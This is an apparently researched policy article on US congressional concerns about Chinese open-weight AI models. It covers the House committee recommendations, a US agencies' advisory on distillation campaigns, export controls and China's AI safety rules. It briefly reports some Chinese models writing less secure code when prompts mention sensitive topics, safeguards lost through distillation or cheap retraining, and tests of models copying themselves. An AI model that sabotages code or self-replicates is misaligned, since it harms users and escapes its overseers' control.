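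The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Americans also have few other open models to choose from. The top American open model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to the Reuters story *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

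Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying its equipment because it worked and they could afford it. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because engineers can adapt a model, rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

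Anysphere's case supports them on that point, but DoorDash's is less helpful to them. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Few phone companies could have replaced their radio towers that quickly. The $5,000 threshold is also low enough that a family of models can count even if the company doesn't depend on it.

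Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid any Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. That makes their use of the models hard to track, but Alibaba also can't charge Airbnb more for a model it already has. The risk of higher prices comes mainly from later versions. The committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. Companies could easily miss this, since few would think to mention Taiwan or Tibet when testing whether a program works.

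### Five groups of recommendations

The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups:

- Build an American alternative. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, and asked Trump to give its developers access to federal computing power and have agencies use their models.
- Know what is running. This includes a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI parts inside a product.
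- Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
- Impose costs on "illicit extraction", meaning distillation without permission.
- Set lasting rules and work with allies.

The strictest recommendation would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government work. The committees also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, which Khanna had asked for in August.

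These measures deal much better with American companies' dependence on Chinese models than with attacks. Criminal gangs can ignore the procurement rules that contractors must follow to keep their contracts. The third group matters most for a hospital facing an attacker who uses GLM-5.3.

Building American open models wouldn't remove the danger, since attackers could use those too. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that Washington should make *safer* open models a national priority rather than leave their development to China. American developers would still have to show that their safeguards work after someone spends a few thousand dollars retraining the model. If they withhold the strongest hacking abilities instead, companies may prefer Chinese models for ordinary security work.

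Politicians had already begun to act on some of these ideas. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two days before the House report came out, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage companies from using them, while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

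The White House was considering a much tougher policy abroad. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relays an August report that it was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI.

### The September advisory

The committees relied partly on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

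Distillation can transfer a model's skills without its safeguards. A student model may learn to program from Claude's answers, but Anthropic's account checks and monitoring don't carry over to it. If distillation also helps Chinese labs catch up sooner, defenders will have less time to prepare.

The agencies describe labs that buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers and switch automatically to another route when an American company blocks one. They recommend three responses:

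1. Watch for signs such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance.
2. Subtly change the answers to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share information among AI developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access.

The agencies go further than most outside analysts by calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, rather than a supplement to it. Some of their details are inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of this, but not how DeepSeek could have copied GPT-5 by the middle of the year. The agencies may have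 good intelligence on the campaigns, but their advisory isn't a reliable guide to which models were trained on the outputs of which others.

### Objections to restricting Chinese models

AISI warns about the risks of open models but also acknowledges their advantages. A company can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Cheap open models also put downward pressure on the prices of closed ones.

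American companies saw in June that a closed model can be withdrawn. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. A business that had just lost Fable would have had an obvious reason to want a model nobody could switch off.

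Even if Congress banned new downloads of GLM-5.3, people would still have their existing copies, and websites outside the United States could continue to offer the model. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

Cloud companies that rent out powerful chips might be one such point, since they could refuse to run models stripped of their safeguards. This would work best for very large models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or at least five of Nvidia's B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. But Z.ai has also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, whose 320 billion parameters need 160 gigabytes and would fit on one B300, which costs about $40,000. The smaller model is presumably worse at hacking, but an attacker could run it without a cloud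 company.

Another reason for caution is that the House committees accused the companies when the investigation had only just begun. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) charged that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". An assistant that answers questions about holiday rentals is a poor example of critical infrastructure. The committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) used similar language to announce the result of the investigation.

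The chairmen's choice of words is a reason to doubt their interpretation of why Chinese companies publish their weights, but not what Airbnb and DoorDash told them or the government's tests of GLM-5.3. The committees see a deliberate strategy to make foreigners dependent, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Beijing does want influence through open models, but a young company with few foreign customers also has ordinary commercial reasons to give its model away, as Meta had with Llama.

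Some experts outside Congress share the chairmen's concern. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says companies will always put lower costs ahead of security. If that's true, disclosure won't change much unless customers object.

### Testing and release rules in China

China also regulates AI developers, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main measures.

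| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release |
| Basic security standard, April 2025 | Recommended | Test for 31 kinds of risk, with set criteria |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Non-binding | Consider risks such as weapons, loss of control and misuse of open models |
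| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Monitor models and prepare for ten types of incident |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Test models before release and throughout their use |

China's compulsory assessment is a significant difference from the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on AI. But the assessment covers criteria such as "core socialist values", discrimination, fair business practices and reliability, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into foreign banks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly deal with content and ordinary security problems, rather than catastrophic risks.

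The assessment is also designed for services open to the public, so it can make a developer improve the chatbot it runs in China but can't control how people in other countries use the weights.

Chinese officials know about the hacking risk. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published tests of 15 programming models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out hacking, but it hasn't published the results.

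Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the voluntary commitments in 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a more specific system with two thresholds. A model near the "yellow line" would need extra protection and oversight before its developer went further, and crossing the "red line" could stop its release.

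Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to what they would do if a model became dangerously capable. California has required large developers to publish and follow such plans since January 2026. Developers of open models would have to assess the danger and decide how to respond before publishing the weights, because they can't withdraw them afterward.

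Beijing may restrict its models for other reasons. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, which they present as a danger for American companies that depend on Chinese models. Those companies could keep the versions they already have but would stop getting better ones. Defenders in other countries would gain time to prepare, as long as Chinese developers kept the new weights on their own servers. If the developers still gave the weights to customers in China, one leaked copy would make the restriction useless.
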